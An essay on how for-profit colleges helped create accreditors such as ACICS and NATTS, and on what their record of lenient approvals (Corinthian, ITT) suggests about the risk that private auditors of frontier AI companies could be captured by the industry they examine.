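# Accreditors created by for-profit colleges and the risk of capture in AI auditing

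## Standards, audits, certificates and accreditation

Governments often rely on private organisations to decide whether a product, company or school meets a public requirement. Laboratories test electrical goods before shops may sell them, and accounting firms check company accounts before investors rely on them. In American higher education, these organisations are called accreditors, and a college needs approval from one before its students can use federal grants and loans. For-profit colleges helped create some accreditors. One of these accreditors, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), kept approving colleges that were defrauding their students.

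Private auditors have begun to examine the companies that build powerful AI systems, much as private accreditors examine colleges, and some new laws and agreements give weight to the auditors' reports. The college case therefore bears on the question of when the public can rely on a private examiner that the examined industry helped to create. Much depends on which part of the work the industry was involved in, because examination has four separate roles and one organisation may hold several of them.

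### The four roles

The common vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international bodies that publish technical standards.

**Standard-setting** is the writing of the requirements. Governments can do it, but in the United States private organisations do much of it. *Harnessing Private Regulation* (McAllister, 2014) counts hundreds of private standard-setters, most of them trade associations, professional societies or membership organisations that exist to write standards. Many of their standards only make one firm's parts fit another's, and manufacturers follow those gladly because incompatible products don't sell. Safety standards are harder to get from an industry because they make companies bear costs that would otherwise fall on other people. In 1990, only about 900 of the 8,500 standards under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI),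 which coordinates private standard-setting in the United States, dealt with health and safety. ANSI tries to limit the influence of any one group by requiring open participation, a balance of interests and a right of appeal.

**Auditing** means gathering information about an organisation or product and objectively evaluating how far it meets requirements set in advance. An audit produces findings, which need not be a yes-or-no verdict.

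In **certification**, a certifier reviews the evidence, decides that the subject meets the standard, and issues a statement saying so. Under the ISO/IEC definition, only a third party can certify; a company that vouches for its own product makes a "declaration". The certifier's statement covers a stated scope and carries no legal guarantee of its own. McAllister explains that a certifier must also keep checking after the first approval, for example by testing samples from shops.

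**Accreditation** is one level higher. An accreditation body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. ISO writes standards for certifiers but issues no certificates itself, and it does not treat accreditation as compulsory. Accreditation bodies belong to an international association, Global ACI, which replaced two older ones. The older associations admitted members after evaluation by their peers, so where no government stepped in, the highest level of checking was accreditation bodies evaluating one another.

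The ISO/IEC glossary uses "third party" for an examiner that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user of the thing being examined. Independence there means freedom from another organisation's control, while impartiality is a separate term that means freedom from conflicts of interest. A laboratory can easily be independent without being impartial if no manufacturer controls it but it depends on manufacturers' fees. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, a study of audit systems in many fields, observe that people disagree about whether a consultant paid by the audited company is a third party. They suggest examining the arrangements instead of the label, such as who selects and pays the auditor, what access the auditor gets and who sees the report.

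### An electric bicycle in New York

An electric bicycle illustrates all four roles. Its lithium-ion battery can overheat and explode, and this has happened often in New York. *Amid a rise in fires and deaths* (Charalambous, 2023) describes a familiar pattern in which a delivery worker leaves a drained battery charging in a hallway overnight and it ignites.

The standard came first. According to its *How UL 2849 Addresses the Risk of Electrical Shock and Fire*, UL Standards & Engagement convened a committee of producers, suppliers, officials, consumers and testing specialists, and in 2020 published UL 2849, a safety standard for e-bike electrical systems. Testers charge and drain the battery in a heated chamber, splash the casing, shake the system for an hour, jolt the battery in six directions and overcharge it through a faulty circuit. A fire, rupture or electrolyte leak counts as a failure.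 The committee still revises the standard, and CPSC's *Meeting with UL Standards & Engagement* (2026) lists a July 2026 meeting about it with two staff from CPSC, the federal product-safety regulator.

Next the manufacturer asks one or more laboratories for a price and a timetable, chooses one to run the tests and issue the certificate, and sends it samples. If the bicycle passes, the manufacturer may put the laboratory's mark on the product. The mark applies only to what the standard covers. UL 2849, for instance, does not cover whether a rider can keep control of the bicycle.

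The laboratories that issue certificates also need approval. In the US, the workplace-safety agency, OSHA, approves those that certify equipment for use at work. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*, a laboratory must have technical ability, follow-up inspections of actual production, a procedure for complaints and complete independence from manufacturers. OSHA staff generally visit the applicant, and the agency invites public comment before it decides. It audits the laboratories it has approved, which must apply for renewal every five years. OSHA calls this approval "recognition" and says that it endorses no product. It also declines to rank the laboratories, so a certificate from the cheapest one counts as much as a certificate from any other.

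A city law gives the certificate its force. Under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 39* (2023), nobody may sell, lease or rent out an e-bike in the city unless an accredited laboratory has certified its electrical system to UL 2849 or another standard that the city has adopted. This made the laboratories gatekeepers, private bodies whose approval a company needs to get money, market access or a legal benefit. The city then had to decide which laboratories to accept. Some commenters wanted only those recognized by OSHA. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption* also kept two other routes, accreditation to ISO/IEC standards for laboratories or for certifiers, partly to give the market flexibility. The original law's penalties were mild, with none for a first violation and at most $1,000 for each later one within two years. Still, the New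 York City Mayor's Office has reported 40 cease-and-desist letters and more than 25 violations against online retailers.

The roles overlap even in this ordinary case. UL Solutions' *E-Bikes Certification*, a sales page from one of the certifying laboratories, says that the company contributed to UL 2849 and involved industry leaders in developing its requirements. UL Research Institutes' *The UL Enterprise Applauds New York City Mayor Eric Adams* (2023) records that UL Solutions and the organisation that published the standard belong to one "UL enterprise", which welcomed the city's law on the day the mayor signed it. These ties do not make the mark unreliable, since rival laboratories can certify to the same standard, OSHA checks the ones it recognises, and a battery fire is hard to explain away. But industry involvement cannot by itself disqualify an examiner, because hardly any system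 of private examination would then qualify.

### Two meanings of "accreditation"

Colleges use the same words differently, which causes confusion. A college accreditor examines and approves colleges, which serve the public, so in the ISO/IEC vocabulary it is a certifier. In other industries, an accreditation body examines only the examiners of such organisations. For colleges, the US Department of Education does this job by deciding whether to rely on a given accreditor when granting access to student aid. The Department calls this decision recognition, the term OSHA also uses for laboratories.

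The auditor or certifier that examines an AI company therefore corresponds to a college accreditor, and the approval of auditors corresponds to the Department's recognition of accreditors. The companies at issue are frontier AI developers, which build general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines that level as no more than a year behind the best. Outsiders cannot check these companies' safety claims from public information, because the companies keep much of the decisive evidence confidential and their published test results rarely show the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

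| | Colleges | E-bikes in New York | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Examined party** | College | Manufacturer | Frontier AI developer |
| **Examiner** | College accreditor | Laboratory that tests and certifies | AI auditor or certifier |
| **Overseer** | Department of Education, through recognition | OSHA or an accreditation body | Government office or accreditation body that approves auditors |
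| **Reward for approval** | Access to federal student aid | Permission to sell in the city | Legal benefits, contracts or better insurance terms, depending on the scheme |
| **People harmed by a wrong approval** | Students and taxpayers | Riders and their neighbours | Users, and people who never dealt with the developer |

The table has no row for the standard-setter because a college accreditor writes the standards it applies. For e-bikes, by contrast, one organisation writes the rules and the manufacturer chooses which laboratory applies them.

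The distinction between these levels matters when drawing lessons from ACICS. Brundage and colleagues, for example, propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Both belong in the overseer row. They are therefore better compared with the Department of Education, which recognised ACICS and played a part in the failure, than with ACICS itself, which was an examiner despite being called an accreditor.

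### Why governments delegate

The most obvious reason agencies use private examiners is workload. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, noted in its recommendation *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012) that many agencies must oversee ever more companies and products without a matching growth in resources. Private examiners bring staff and expertise, can visit more often, and can work in countries where an American inspector would have trouble going. McAllister, whose research was the basis for the recommendation, gives the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which authorises radio and telephone equipment. In 2000 it received 3,168 applications and processed 83.5 percent of them itself. In 2011 it received 13,645 and processed 218, leaving the rest to private certifiers, while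 its own staff for the work stayed at roughly seven to ten people. These figures are good evidence on speed and public cost, but they don't show how many of the certificates were correct.

The argument for private auditing of AI depends more on expertise. Brundage and colleagues think most governments would struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and to keep up with changes in the models. They want private auditors to examine AI systems while governments set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and punish negligent work. This division of labour is reasonable, though several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would presumably get some of the business.

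Another attraction of private certification is its distance from politics. McAllister cites kosher food and fire safety as fields where it overcame political and budgetary obstacles that had hampered government. By the early 1920s Underwriters Laboratories, the forerunner of today's UL organisations, was putting its label on more than 500 million products a year. By 1970 the Orthodox Union had over 750 supervisors certifying more than 2,500 kosher products. Brundage and colleagues also worry that government auditing would concentrate power further, since governments will already regulate AI and use it for national security. Keeping auditing out of government does not, however, protect auditors from the industry's influence.

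Delegation does not always save money or time. When the Environmental Protection Agency designed its greenhouse gas reporting system, it considered private verifiers but chose automated checks and its own site audits instead. To use private verifiers, it would have had to write protocols, approve the verifiers and screen each one for conflicts of interest. It would then have waited perhaps three to six months for their work and still had to check the data for consistency. The Food and Drug Administration built a programme of private inspections for medical device makers at considerable expense, but companies seldom used it. When a private inspector reported possible violations, the agency still had to send its own staff to collect evidence for formal enforcement.

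### What governments give up

That last difficulty points to the main loss, first-hand knowledge. An agency that relies on a certifier instead of inspecting a factory itself knows only what the certifier chose to write down, and in one pilot programme for medical devices the narrative part of the auditors' reports ranged from three pages to twenty. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent who has different interests and better information. McAllister notes that private examination makes the problem worse than usual, because the certifier is also the paid agent of the company it examines.

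Competition among examiners can add to the pressure. If customers want a certificate and care little how hard it was to get, lenient certifiers gain business. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warned of such a "race to the bottom" in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), and observed that poor certificates also damage trust in sound ones. It proposed removing bad certifiers as part of the remedy, but did not want to set the bar for entry so high that it kept out newcomers with better methods. Industry influence can also do lasting damage to an examiner's judgement, a problem called capture.

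Private auditing may also leave the public knowing less about whether companies comply. ACUS warned that existing standards for private examiners can include confidentiality provisions, and advised agencies to write reporting rules that would let people learn as much about a company's compliance as they would have from government inspections. This is important for AI because commercial secrecy is one of the reasons for having auditors.

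ACUS insisted that an agency must still answer for the result when it delegates assessments, and it listed ways to oversee the examiners: audit a number of their assessments each year, buy products off the shelf and test them, investigate complaints, and suspend or expel examiners who break the rules. All of that takes staff and money, and the agency delegated because it was short of both. Some of this oversight can go undone, as it did in the US organic food programme. Its regulations called for an outside panel to review how the Department of Agriculture approved organic certifiers. When the department's inspector general looked into the programme in 2010, officials had never set up the panel, reportedly for lack of budget.

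## How for-profit colleges created accreditors that opened federal aid

The association that became ACICS began in Chicago in 1912, 32 years before the GI Bill. Benjamin Franklin Williams, the president of a commercial college in Des Moines, Iowa, invited 22 other heads of private business schools to the Hotel La Salle, where they formed the National Association of Accredited Commercial Schools. Their schools enrolled only a fraction of the 155,000 people then studying at private business schools, where the core subjects were typing, shorthand and accounting. According to an industry history, the Imagine America Foundation's *Heritage Series Part IV*, Williams wanted the association to raise standards in commercial education and, as far as the law allowed, "to protect the interest and enlarge the usefulness of member schools", so from the start the same body both judged schools and promoted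 them.

The word "accredited" in the association's name originally meant that it had accepted a school's application for membership. The Imagine America Foundation's history, *Setting a Standard for Career Education*, records only that the meaning changed later. Some school owners disliked the idea of accreditation, and the history describes a rival association, formed in 1931, that questioned whether any organisation had the authority to call itself the accreditor of its own members. In December 1942, both associations joined a wartime council to tell officials what private business schools could offer the war effort. School owners had seldom travelled to Washington before then, but the council made the city the centre of their activity.

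A self-created accreditor is one founded, governed or largely shaped by the organisations it approves. The term fits both the accreditors that for-profit schools set up and the regional accreditors, which approve the country's most prestigious universities.

### The GI Bill and the list of 1952

The GI Bill of 1944 paid for returning soldiers to study, and the Veterans Administration (VA) sent tuition directly to their schools. *Truman, Eisenhower, and the First GI Bill Scandal* (Whitman, 2017) describes owners who set their fees at the VA's maximum, falsified attendance records and billed for students who had never enrolled. Some veterans also abused the program, signing up for television repair courses and dropping out once they had the free television. The number of for-profit schools tripled in five years. About three million veterans used the benefit at trade, business and correspondence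 schools, compared with 2.2 million at four-year colleges.

Carl Gray, the head of the VA, reported in January 1950 on 1,237 schools with irregular or questionable practices, of which 963 were for-profit. In February 1952, a House committee under Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat, counted about fifty court cases that had convicted schools or their executives of fraud and abuse, with ninety more pending. The committee had "no doubt" that hundreds of millions of dollars had been spent on worthless training. A later presidential commission cited an estimate that only 20 percent of the 1.68 million veterans who attended for-profit schools had finished their courses. These figures come from official inquiries under presidents of both parties, although Whitman, who cites them, is a critic of the industry and wrote speeches for President Obama's education secretary.

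In 1952 Congress passed a new law for veterans of the Korean War, under which the VA paid the veteran, who then paid the school. Whitman credits this change with stopping the for-profit sector's growth almost immediately. The law also barred the VA from paying for unaccredited, non-degree courses at for-profit schools if more than 85 percent of the students were veterans. The idea was that a worthwhile course would attract at least a few people spending their own money. Accredited courses were exempt from the limit, which gave owners a new reason to want accreditation.

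The same 1952 law gave accreditors their first federal role. The U.S. Congress directed the Commissioner of Education, then the top federal education official, to publish a list of accreditors he judged to be "reliable authority as to the quality of training". State agencies, which approved courses for veterans, could then rely on those accreditors' decisions, but they did not have to. Accreditation was only one of four grounds for approval in that section, so it was useful to a school but not compulsory. Another ground was that the state already counted the course towards a high school diploma.

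Congress turned to private accreditors partly because the government had already tried and failed to grade colleges itself. In 1911 Kendrick Babcock, an official at the federal Bureau of Education, classified colleges by how well their graduates did in graduate study. The planned publication caused such an uproar that President Taft ordered the list withheld, and President Wilson declined to reverse him. The Bureau instead published a directory of institutions that others had accredited or approved. *Understanding College Accreditation's Current Weaknesses Through an Historical Lens* (2026), a history from the advocacy group Veterans Education Success, treats this defeat as the reason federal officials avoided judging quality for decades.

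In 1952 the Office of Education, a forerunner of today's Department, could not review the accreditors in detail, so its commissioner, Earl McGrath, published the ones already in that directory as his list. The directory omitted several young accreditors of for-profit trade schools, and McGrath reportedly feared that adding them would let in diploma mills. According to Whitman, the Office added the trade schools' accreditors only in the late 1950s.

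None of this required bad faith. School owners wanted a seal that set them apart from worse competitors. Officials needed a quick test of quality, and the VA and the states were short of staff. The seal already existed, cost the government almost nothing and spared officials from setting standards themselves. But once money depended on the seal, admitting a weak school put students and public money at risk, where before it had mostly embarrassed the accreditor. Expelling a school could now take away its income. Whitman quotes Chester Finn, later an official in the Reagan administration, who likened accreditation to a private club that could choose its own members but was "scarcely equipped to police their handling of the government's money".

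### Trade schools and the student loan laws

For some years less money was at stake. Congress excluded for-profit schools from the first federal student loans in 1958 because of its experience with the GI Bill. In 1965 the Johnson administration proposed admitting trade schools to the same guaranteed loan programme as colleges, but Congress set up a separate one so that it could adjust each if problems appeared. The U.S. Congress' *National Vocational Student Loan Insurance Act of 1965* (1965) became law on 22 October and insured loans to students at business, trade and technical schools. It began with an estimated $19 million in loans, compared with up to $1.4 billion under the Higher Education Act that followed in November. President Johnson defended the vocational law by saying that fewer than half of young Americans went to college.

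The for-profit schools were organising while Congress debated the loan bill. The House Committee on Education and Labor's hearing record, *National Vocational Student Loan Insurance Act of 1965* (1965), covers three days in early April and reprints the directory and operating criteria of the Accrediting Commission for Business Schools. Lawmakers therefore already had a list of approved schools.

Trade schools, which taught manual and technical occupations, had only just begun to build their own list. According to *Celebrating 50 Years*, a chronology by ACCSC, the successor to the accreditor they created, representatives of 35 schools met in Chicago on 19 March 1965 to form the National Association of Trade and Technical Schools (NATTS). The board of its accrediting commission first met on 20 October, two days before the loan act became law, and NATTS accepted its first 24 member schools at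 that meeting. In December 1966 NATTS met the Office of Education to discuss recognition and clarify the meaning of "an eligible institution", a term defined in a section of the loan act, according to Justia's *1997 U.S. Code* (1997). NATTS applied for federal listing in April 1967 and received it on 24 August, less than two and a half years after the Chicago meeting.

Federal officials had few standards for judging such an applicant. NATTS appeared before a review committee in July 1967, but Veterans Education Success dates the formal process for recognising accreditors to 1968. That year, according to New America's *Higher Education Accreditation*, the commissioner created an advisory committee to help develop criteria for reviewing them. Accreditors of for-profit schools were already on the list before those criteria were developed.

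Congress merged the vocational loans into the main programme in 1968, which removed any effective cap on them. Terrel Bell, who later ran the programme, told Congress that his agency had only 50 people on staff when "the floodgates were opened". Between 1970 and 1973, the number of students with federal loans at one correspondence school, Advance Schools, rose from 1,209 to 80,891. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1975, leaving more than $100 million in guaranteed loans outstanding. Congress gave the Office of Education authority to act against schools in 1972, and by July 1975 the Office had removed 340 from the aid programmes.

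The seal helped sell these courses. The Federal Trade Commission found that prospective students often took a mere mention of the federal government to mean that officials had inspected a course. In 1971 the journalist Carl Bernstein pointed out that the phrase "accredited by an agency approved by the U.S. Office of Education" described a seal handed out by the businessmen who ran the schools. The phrase was true, but a student could easily conclude that someone independent had checked the teaching.

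In June 1973 the Office of Education wrote to the Association of Independent Colleges and Schools (AICS), the descendant of the 1912 association, because 13 of its accredited schools had closed within eight months, many after students had borrowed to pay in advance. The official in charge of accreditation thought AICS should have done more to spot the failing schools, since questionable recruitment had usually produced very high dropout rates before they closed. One AICS school in San Antonio sent recruiters to the welfare office on days when people collected food stamps. Whitman cites a confidential memo in which the head of AICS observed that many of these recruits were migrant farm workers who would soon move on, "automatically producing a dropout that would be very profitable to the institution". AICS therefore understood how such a school made its money, which makes its failure to follow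 up harder to attribute to ignorance.

### The Nunn hearings

According to The Century Foundation, William Bennett, President Reagan's education secretary, objected in the 1980s that some accredited schools were graduating large numbers of students who then failed the state licensing exam for their trade. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Accrediting Standards Assailed as ‘Too Loose’* reported that many of the accreditors' board members were current or former executives of the schools. It also described a Department of Education study that criticised auditor shopping, the practice of changing examiners to get a more lenient one. Some schools switched accreditors after losing approval, or because they disliked the scrutiny. The accreditors replied that many applicants dropped out because they found the rules too rigorous. NATTS said it had approved 83 percent of the schools that completed its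 process in the previous two years. That figure cannot settle whether the standards were too loose, because it leaves out the schools that dropped out and doesn't measure the quality of those that passed.

A Senate subcommittee under Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, opened an inquiry into student loans in 1989. It held eight days of hearings in 1990, with nearly fifty witnesses. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Abuses in Federal Student Aid Programs* (1990) records the three days on licensing and accreditation, when school owners and officials of accrediting bodies testified.

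To receive federal aid, a school then needed a state licence, accreditation from a recognised accreditor, and the Department of Education's certification of its finances and its capacity to teach. Pitsch (1990), in *Lax Student-Loan Regulation Invites Abuses, Witnesses Tell Senate Panel*, reported that Nunn's investigators found failings in all three approvals and compared the arrangement to "putting the prisoners in charge of running the prison". They described a school that had put together a makeshift library for a site visit, and found that owners routinely opened branch campuses, which escaped further scrutiny once the main campus was accredited. The Department's inspector general, James Thomas, added that rules protecting accredited schools often stopped officials from acting even when they identified major problems.

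Nunn's subcommittee had also subpoenaed the records of seven accreditors. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, counted their decisions. GAO's *School Accreditation by Agencies* (1990) covers 5,585 for-profit schools and branches. Over five years, the seven accreditors approved 1,880 first-time applicants and refused 281. They renewed 2,330 accreditations and terminated 315. One accreditor had accredited 65 branch campuses without visiting them. AICS, NATTS and the cosmetology schools' accreditor said their policies required visits but did not provide figures.

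AICS seems to have found it much easier to refuse new applicants than to expel members. It refused 120 new applicants and approved 149, a refusal rate of about 45 percent, compared with about 10 percent for NATTS. (Elsewhere in the same report, GAO counts only 57 new AICS accreditations, which would make the refusal rate even higher.) But AICS terminated only 55 schools in the period, and it had 930 accredited schools and branches in 1990. These counts don't show how many members deserved expulsion.

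The subcommittee published its final report in May 1991 without a dissenting vote. Pitsch (1991), in *Student-Loan Program Lambasted in Subcommittee Report*, summarised its finding that accreditors were often trade-school owners and officials and failed to scrutinise the schools' business and teaching. Student Defense's *Quality Assurance Initiative Putting Taxpayers and Students First* quotes the conclusion that the three approvals together provided "little or no assurance" that schools were educating students effectively. The senators wanted the Department to write minimum standards for every accreditor of for-profit schools. They also accused the Department of "gross mismanagement, ineptitude, and/or neglect" and faulted Congress for failing to agree on a way to reduce defaults.

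Loan defaults were the most visible sign of the problem. Between the 1983 and 1987 academic years, 39 percent of trade-school borrowers defaulted, compared with 10 percent at four-year colleges. This gap can't all be blamed on the accreditors, because trade schools enrolled many poor and badly prepared students who would have found repayment harder wherever they studied. The testimony about sham libraries and unvisited branches is better evidence against the accreditors because it concerns their own work.

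As senators questioned whether accreditors were too close to the schools, the industry fought back by lobbying through its accrediting associations. According to the Century Foundation, NATTS launched a lobbying campaign in 1989 that cost $1 million a year. It hired a former presidential campaign manager to court Democrats and a former Reagan aide to court Republicans, and it got students who feared losing their loans to send thousands of postcards to Congress. In 1990 NATTS and AICS combined in a single trade group, the Career College Association, and the following year AICS's accrediting work took the name ACICS.

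In November 1990 Congress bypassed the accreditors' judgement with a budget law that expelled schools from the loan programmes if more than 35 percent of their borrowers defaulted. The law eventually removed 607 schools, all of which must have been accredited, because their students could not have borrowed otherwise. In 1992 Congress tightened the default limits and required accreditors to separate from trade associations, but it left accreditors in charge of entry to federal aid.

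### Whether the accreditors were built to reach federal money

Accreditors of for-profit schools came to be called "national" because they worked across the country. Veterans Education Success argues that this kind of accreditation "was devised primarily as a means of enabling access to federal subsidies". Testing that claim requires distinguishing when each association was founded, when it began accrediting, and when the federal government listed it.

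| | Association founded | Accrediting began | Federal listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Business schools (later ACICS)** | 1912 | After 1912, and probably by the late 1950s | Probably the late 1950s |
| **Trade schools (NATTS)** | March 1965 | October 1965 | August 1967 |
| **Regional accreditors** | 1885 to 1924 | Early 20th century | First list under the 1952 law |

The claim is persuasive for NATTS. The association took shape in the same months as the loan bill, and it applied for federal listing soon after publishing its first list of accredited schools. The evidence is circumstantial, since ACCSC's chronology does not mention the loan act, and the founders may also have wanted to set themselves apart from disreputable rivals, as Williams had. But it's hard to believe that they ignored a bill that would let their students borrow with a federal guarantee.

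The claim is wrong about why the business schools' association was founded, but it may be right about what the association became. No one in 1912 could have been planning for the GI Bill, and the association's early contact with federal money, through training First World War veterans, also came later. At some point in the following decades, "accredited" changed from meaning membership to meaning a judgement about quality, and federal money was a strong reason to make or keep that change. Bell, who oversaw the loan programme and later became Reagan's first education secretary, remembered some associations as "creatures of the owners" whose policies were designed to qualify their schools for federal assistance. The evidence supports little more than that claim about some associations.

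The founders' motives may matter less than the claim implies. By the 1980s, critics were making the same complaints about AICS, which was founded for respectable reasons, and NATTS, which was probably founded for financial gain.

### The regional accreditors as a hard case

An accreditor created by the colleges it oversees can still work well. Colleges in New England formed the first regional accreditor in 1885, and the last dates from 1924. The Center for American Progress' *Hooked on Accreditation* says that representatives of the member colleges set the standards and made sure that schools met them, as in a trade association. Veterans Education Success still credits these accreditors with several decades of honest work and with helping American universities catch up with British and German ones.

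The group's explanation begins in 1871, when the University of Michigan started inspecting the state's high schools to decide whose graduates it could safely admit. The university paid for the visits and had to teach anyone it admitted by mistake, so it had good reason to be careful. Colleges lost some of this discipline when they began to accredit one another, but they had other safeguards. Practising faculty made the judgements, and they cared more about their disciplines than about enrolment. States, churches and donors covered much of the colleges' costs, so the colleges could afford to turn students away. The main reward for accreditation was prestige, which a bad member would have reduced for the rest. Owners of a trade school that lived on tuition had much less reason to worry about a weak fellow member, and they stood to lose much more if an examiner was strict.

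This account is plausible but hard to prove, because the regional accreditors also had easier colleges to judge. A public university with a state budget has little reason to invent students, whoever accredits it. The fairest comparison would be a regional accreditor that examined for-profit schools. The Southern regional association came close to this, with a commission for occupational schools that was one of the seven accreditors in GAO's count. The commission reported visiting every school before accrediting it, a better record than some of the others had. But it refused only 6 new applicants while approving 94, and it terminated 19 schools in five years, at the end of which it accredited 439 schools and branches. Its termination rate was slightly below the average for all seven. The counts don't show how good its applicants were, but they give no sign that a regional parent made an accreditor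 tougher on for-profit schools.

The regional accreditors now approve some for-profit colleges as well as nearly all public ones (Center for American Progress, 2016). Veterans Education Success argues that they have become more lenient since the late twentieth century, as public and non-profit colleges came to depend more on tuition and administrators displaced faculty in the accreditors' decisions. Its evidence is more historical than quantitative. If it is right, the regional accreditors declined without a change in the kind of ownership they had, after their members began to need students' money as badly as the trade schools did.

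## What accreditor capture means and whether ACICS shows it

An approving body is captured when the organisations it approves influence it so that its decisions persistently favour them over its public purpose. Every examiner makes some mistakes, so the decisions count as biased only if a long run of mistakes mostly favours those organisations. The influence can come through board seats, fees or help in writing the rules, without anyone taking a bribe or acting in bad faith.

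It is hard to prove that capture led an accreditor to approve bad colleges, because several other causes look much the same from outside.

An accreditor may have approved a fraudulent college simply because the college lied to it. A deceived accreditor corrects itself once it learns the truth, so telling deception from capture requires evidence of what the accreditor knew and when. If it renewed the approval despite having proof of fraud, deception doesn't explain the decision.

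An accreditor may also lack the staff or legal powers to find out what its colleges are doing. In that case, we would expect other accreditors with similar staff and powers to fail in the same way, and we would expect the accreditor to have at least taken easy steps, such as sending a letter demanding an explanation.

Some standards measure only process. Center for American Progress' *How College Accreditors Miss the Mark on Student Outcomes* (2018) describes regional accreditors that mainly check whether a college has a procedure for improving its teaching, so a college with poor results can honestly pass. Evidence that the standards are at fault would be a problem they did not cover. If they covered it and the accreditor overlooked the breach, the standards are not to blame.

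Finally, the people who run the accreditor may sincerely agree with the industry, perhaps because they believe career colleges give poor students a chance nobody else offers. If so, we would expect them to demand the same quality of evidence whether it helps or hurts a college, and we would expect outsiders with no stake to sometimes reach the same conclusions from the same facts. This explanation overlaps with capture, since an industry can fill a board with people who honestly share its views. If the accreditor favors the industry because of the industry's influence over the board, that counts as capture.

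### Who sat on the council and who paid

A council of 15 unpaid commissioners made ACICS's final accreditation decisions. In February 2016, ProPublica's *Who's Regulating For-Profit Schools?* covered everyone who had served on the council since 2010. Two-thirds had worked as executives of for-profit schools while serving. A third came from schools that faced consumer-protection lawsuits, investigations by state attorneys general or federal financial monitoring.

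Two of the commissioners worked for Corinthian Colleges, a chain that went bankrupt in 2015, and two for ITT Technical Institute, which collapsed the following year. Corinthian's executive vice president, Beth Wilson, joined the council in 2014, less than three months after California's attorney general sued the company over deceptive advertising and false job-placement figures. The lawsuit alleged that Wilson had ordered employees to alter those figures. She did not respond to ProPublica, and ACICS said she resigned in mid-2014.

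None of these appointments broke federal rules, which required only a small fraction of commissioners to come from outside the industry. Accreditors of non-profit colleges also draw most of their decision-makers from the colleges they approve. ACICS's president, Albert Gray, pointed out that commissioners did not sit in on hearings about their own schools. Recusal addresses the most obvious conflict of interest but not the interests that schools share. For example, a commissioner whose school reports doubtful placement figures has a reason to oppose strict placement checks at any school.

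The colleges also funded ACICS through membership fees. In *Up to the Job?*, a study for a progressive think tank, Miller (2015) puts ACICS's revenue at $15 million and its staff at 50.

How much any one college mattered to that income depends partly on how one counts colleges, and the published totals differ. Gray (2015), in *Testimony of Albert C. Gray*, told senators that ACICS had more than 900 colleges and schools in the United States and abroad. Miller (2016), in *ACICS Must Go*, used a figure of 725 from federal data. Both totals include branches. At a federal hearing in June 2016, a member of the advisory committee listed 245 institutions and 674 additional locations, or 919 in all (U.S. Department of Education, 2016). Miller found only 269 main campuses among the 725. Foreign campuses and small sites without their own entry in the federal data probably account for most of the gap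 between the two totals.

After removing closed campuses and grouping the rest by owner or name, Miller counted even fewer paying customers, about 174 organisations. ITT alone had 140 of the 725 campuses, so if fees were proportional to the number of campuses, it provided roughly a fifth of ACICS's fee income.

### Corinthian and ITT

Corinthian recruited low-income students to expensive courses that they paid for largely with student loans. ACICS accredited some of its campuses, while ACCSC, the successor to the trade schools' accreditor, NATTS, accredited the rest. Both accreditors had been created by for-profit schools and depended on those schools' fees. The table lists their public actions, as Miller reports them.

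| | ACCSC | ACICS |
|---|---|---|
| **December 2010 to April 2012** | Ordered a campus in Georgia to show why it should keep its accreditation, then questioned its placement figures for 16 months | Occasionally postponed a decision |
| **2013** | No new step on record | Renewed several campuses |
| **April and May 2014** | Required independent checks of at least 25 percent of reported job placements | Renewed two campuses and authorised a new branch |
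| **July to September 2014** | Warned five campuses, then all of them | No public action |
| **October and November 2014** | Terminated two campuses | Put two campuses on its "honor roll" |
| **December 2015** | | Ordered three campuses to show why they should keep their accreditation |

The Department of Education began to force Corinthian out of business in June 2014, when it delayed the company's federal money because Corinthian had not handed over placement data on time. Investigations by the Department and by California then found repeated falsification of placement rates. ACICS praised Corinthian campuses on its honor roll five months after the Department delayed the money, although the honor roll recognised an "excellent understanding" of the accreditation process and was not strictly a prize for teaching. ACCSC's oversight was also weak. It stopped asking questions in 2012 after Corinthian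 closed the Georgia campus, and it did not withdraw accreditation from any Corinthian campus before the Department acted.

ACICS may have done more in private. In an October 2015 letter, it reported that 106 reviews of Corinthian campuses had found 31 problems at 22 of them, and that the company had fixed nearly all. The Senate HELP Committee's *Reauthorizing the Higher Education Act* (2017) records a June 2015 hearing at which Gray defended this work. He told Senator Elizabeth Warren that ACICS had found no evidence that Corinthian lied to or defrauded its students. When Senator Chris Murphy suggested that he would do better to admit a mistake, Gray replied that accreditors did make mistakes but that "This was not one of those mistakes." He argued that Corinthian had collapsed from financial pressure and not from breaking any rule. But that pressure came from the delay in federal money,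 which resulted from the dispute about placement data.

The record on ITT is weaker evidence. ACICS was the chain's only accreditor in Miller's list, so nobody can compare its conduct with another accreditor's. By June 2015, according to Warren, two federal agencies and one state had sued ITT for deceptive practices, and 18 other state attorneys general were investigating it. ACICS did not challenge the chain's accreditation until April 2016, two months before its own federal review, when it ordered ITT to show why it should stay accredited. At that point, none of the investigations had ended in a settlement, and ITT had admitted nothing. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Senator Warren Applauds Education Department's Decision to Withdraw Recognition of For-Profit Accreditor* (2016) accuses ACICS of rubber-stamping ITT until it collapsed, which overlooks the April order but is otherwise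 close to the truth.

Critics have made much of the honor roll. Miller counts 90 listings for campuses of 12 companies that state or federal officials investigated. The timing weakens this figure. ITT had 22 of the listings, all between 2009 and 2011, before most of the investigations into it had begun. The listings for Westwood College are more telling. ACICS honoured one of its campuses in 2010, a year after its parent company had paid the Department of Justice $7 million to settle claims about federal aid, and honoured more in 2014, two years after a settlement with Colorado over misleading students. (The company admitted no wrongdoing in either.)

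### How the students fared

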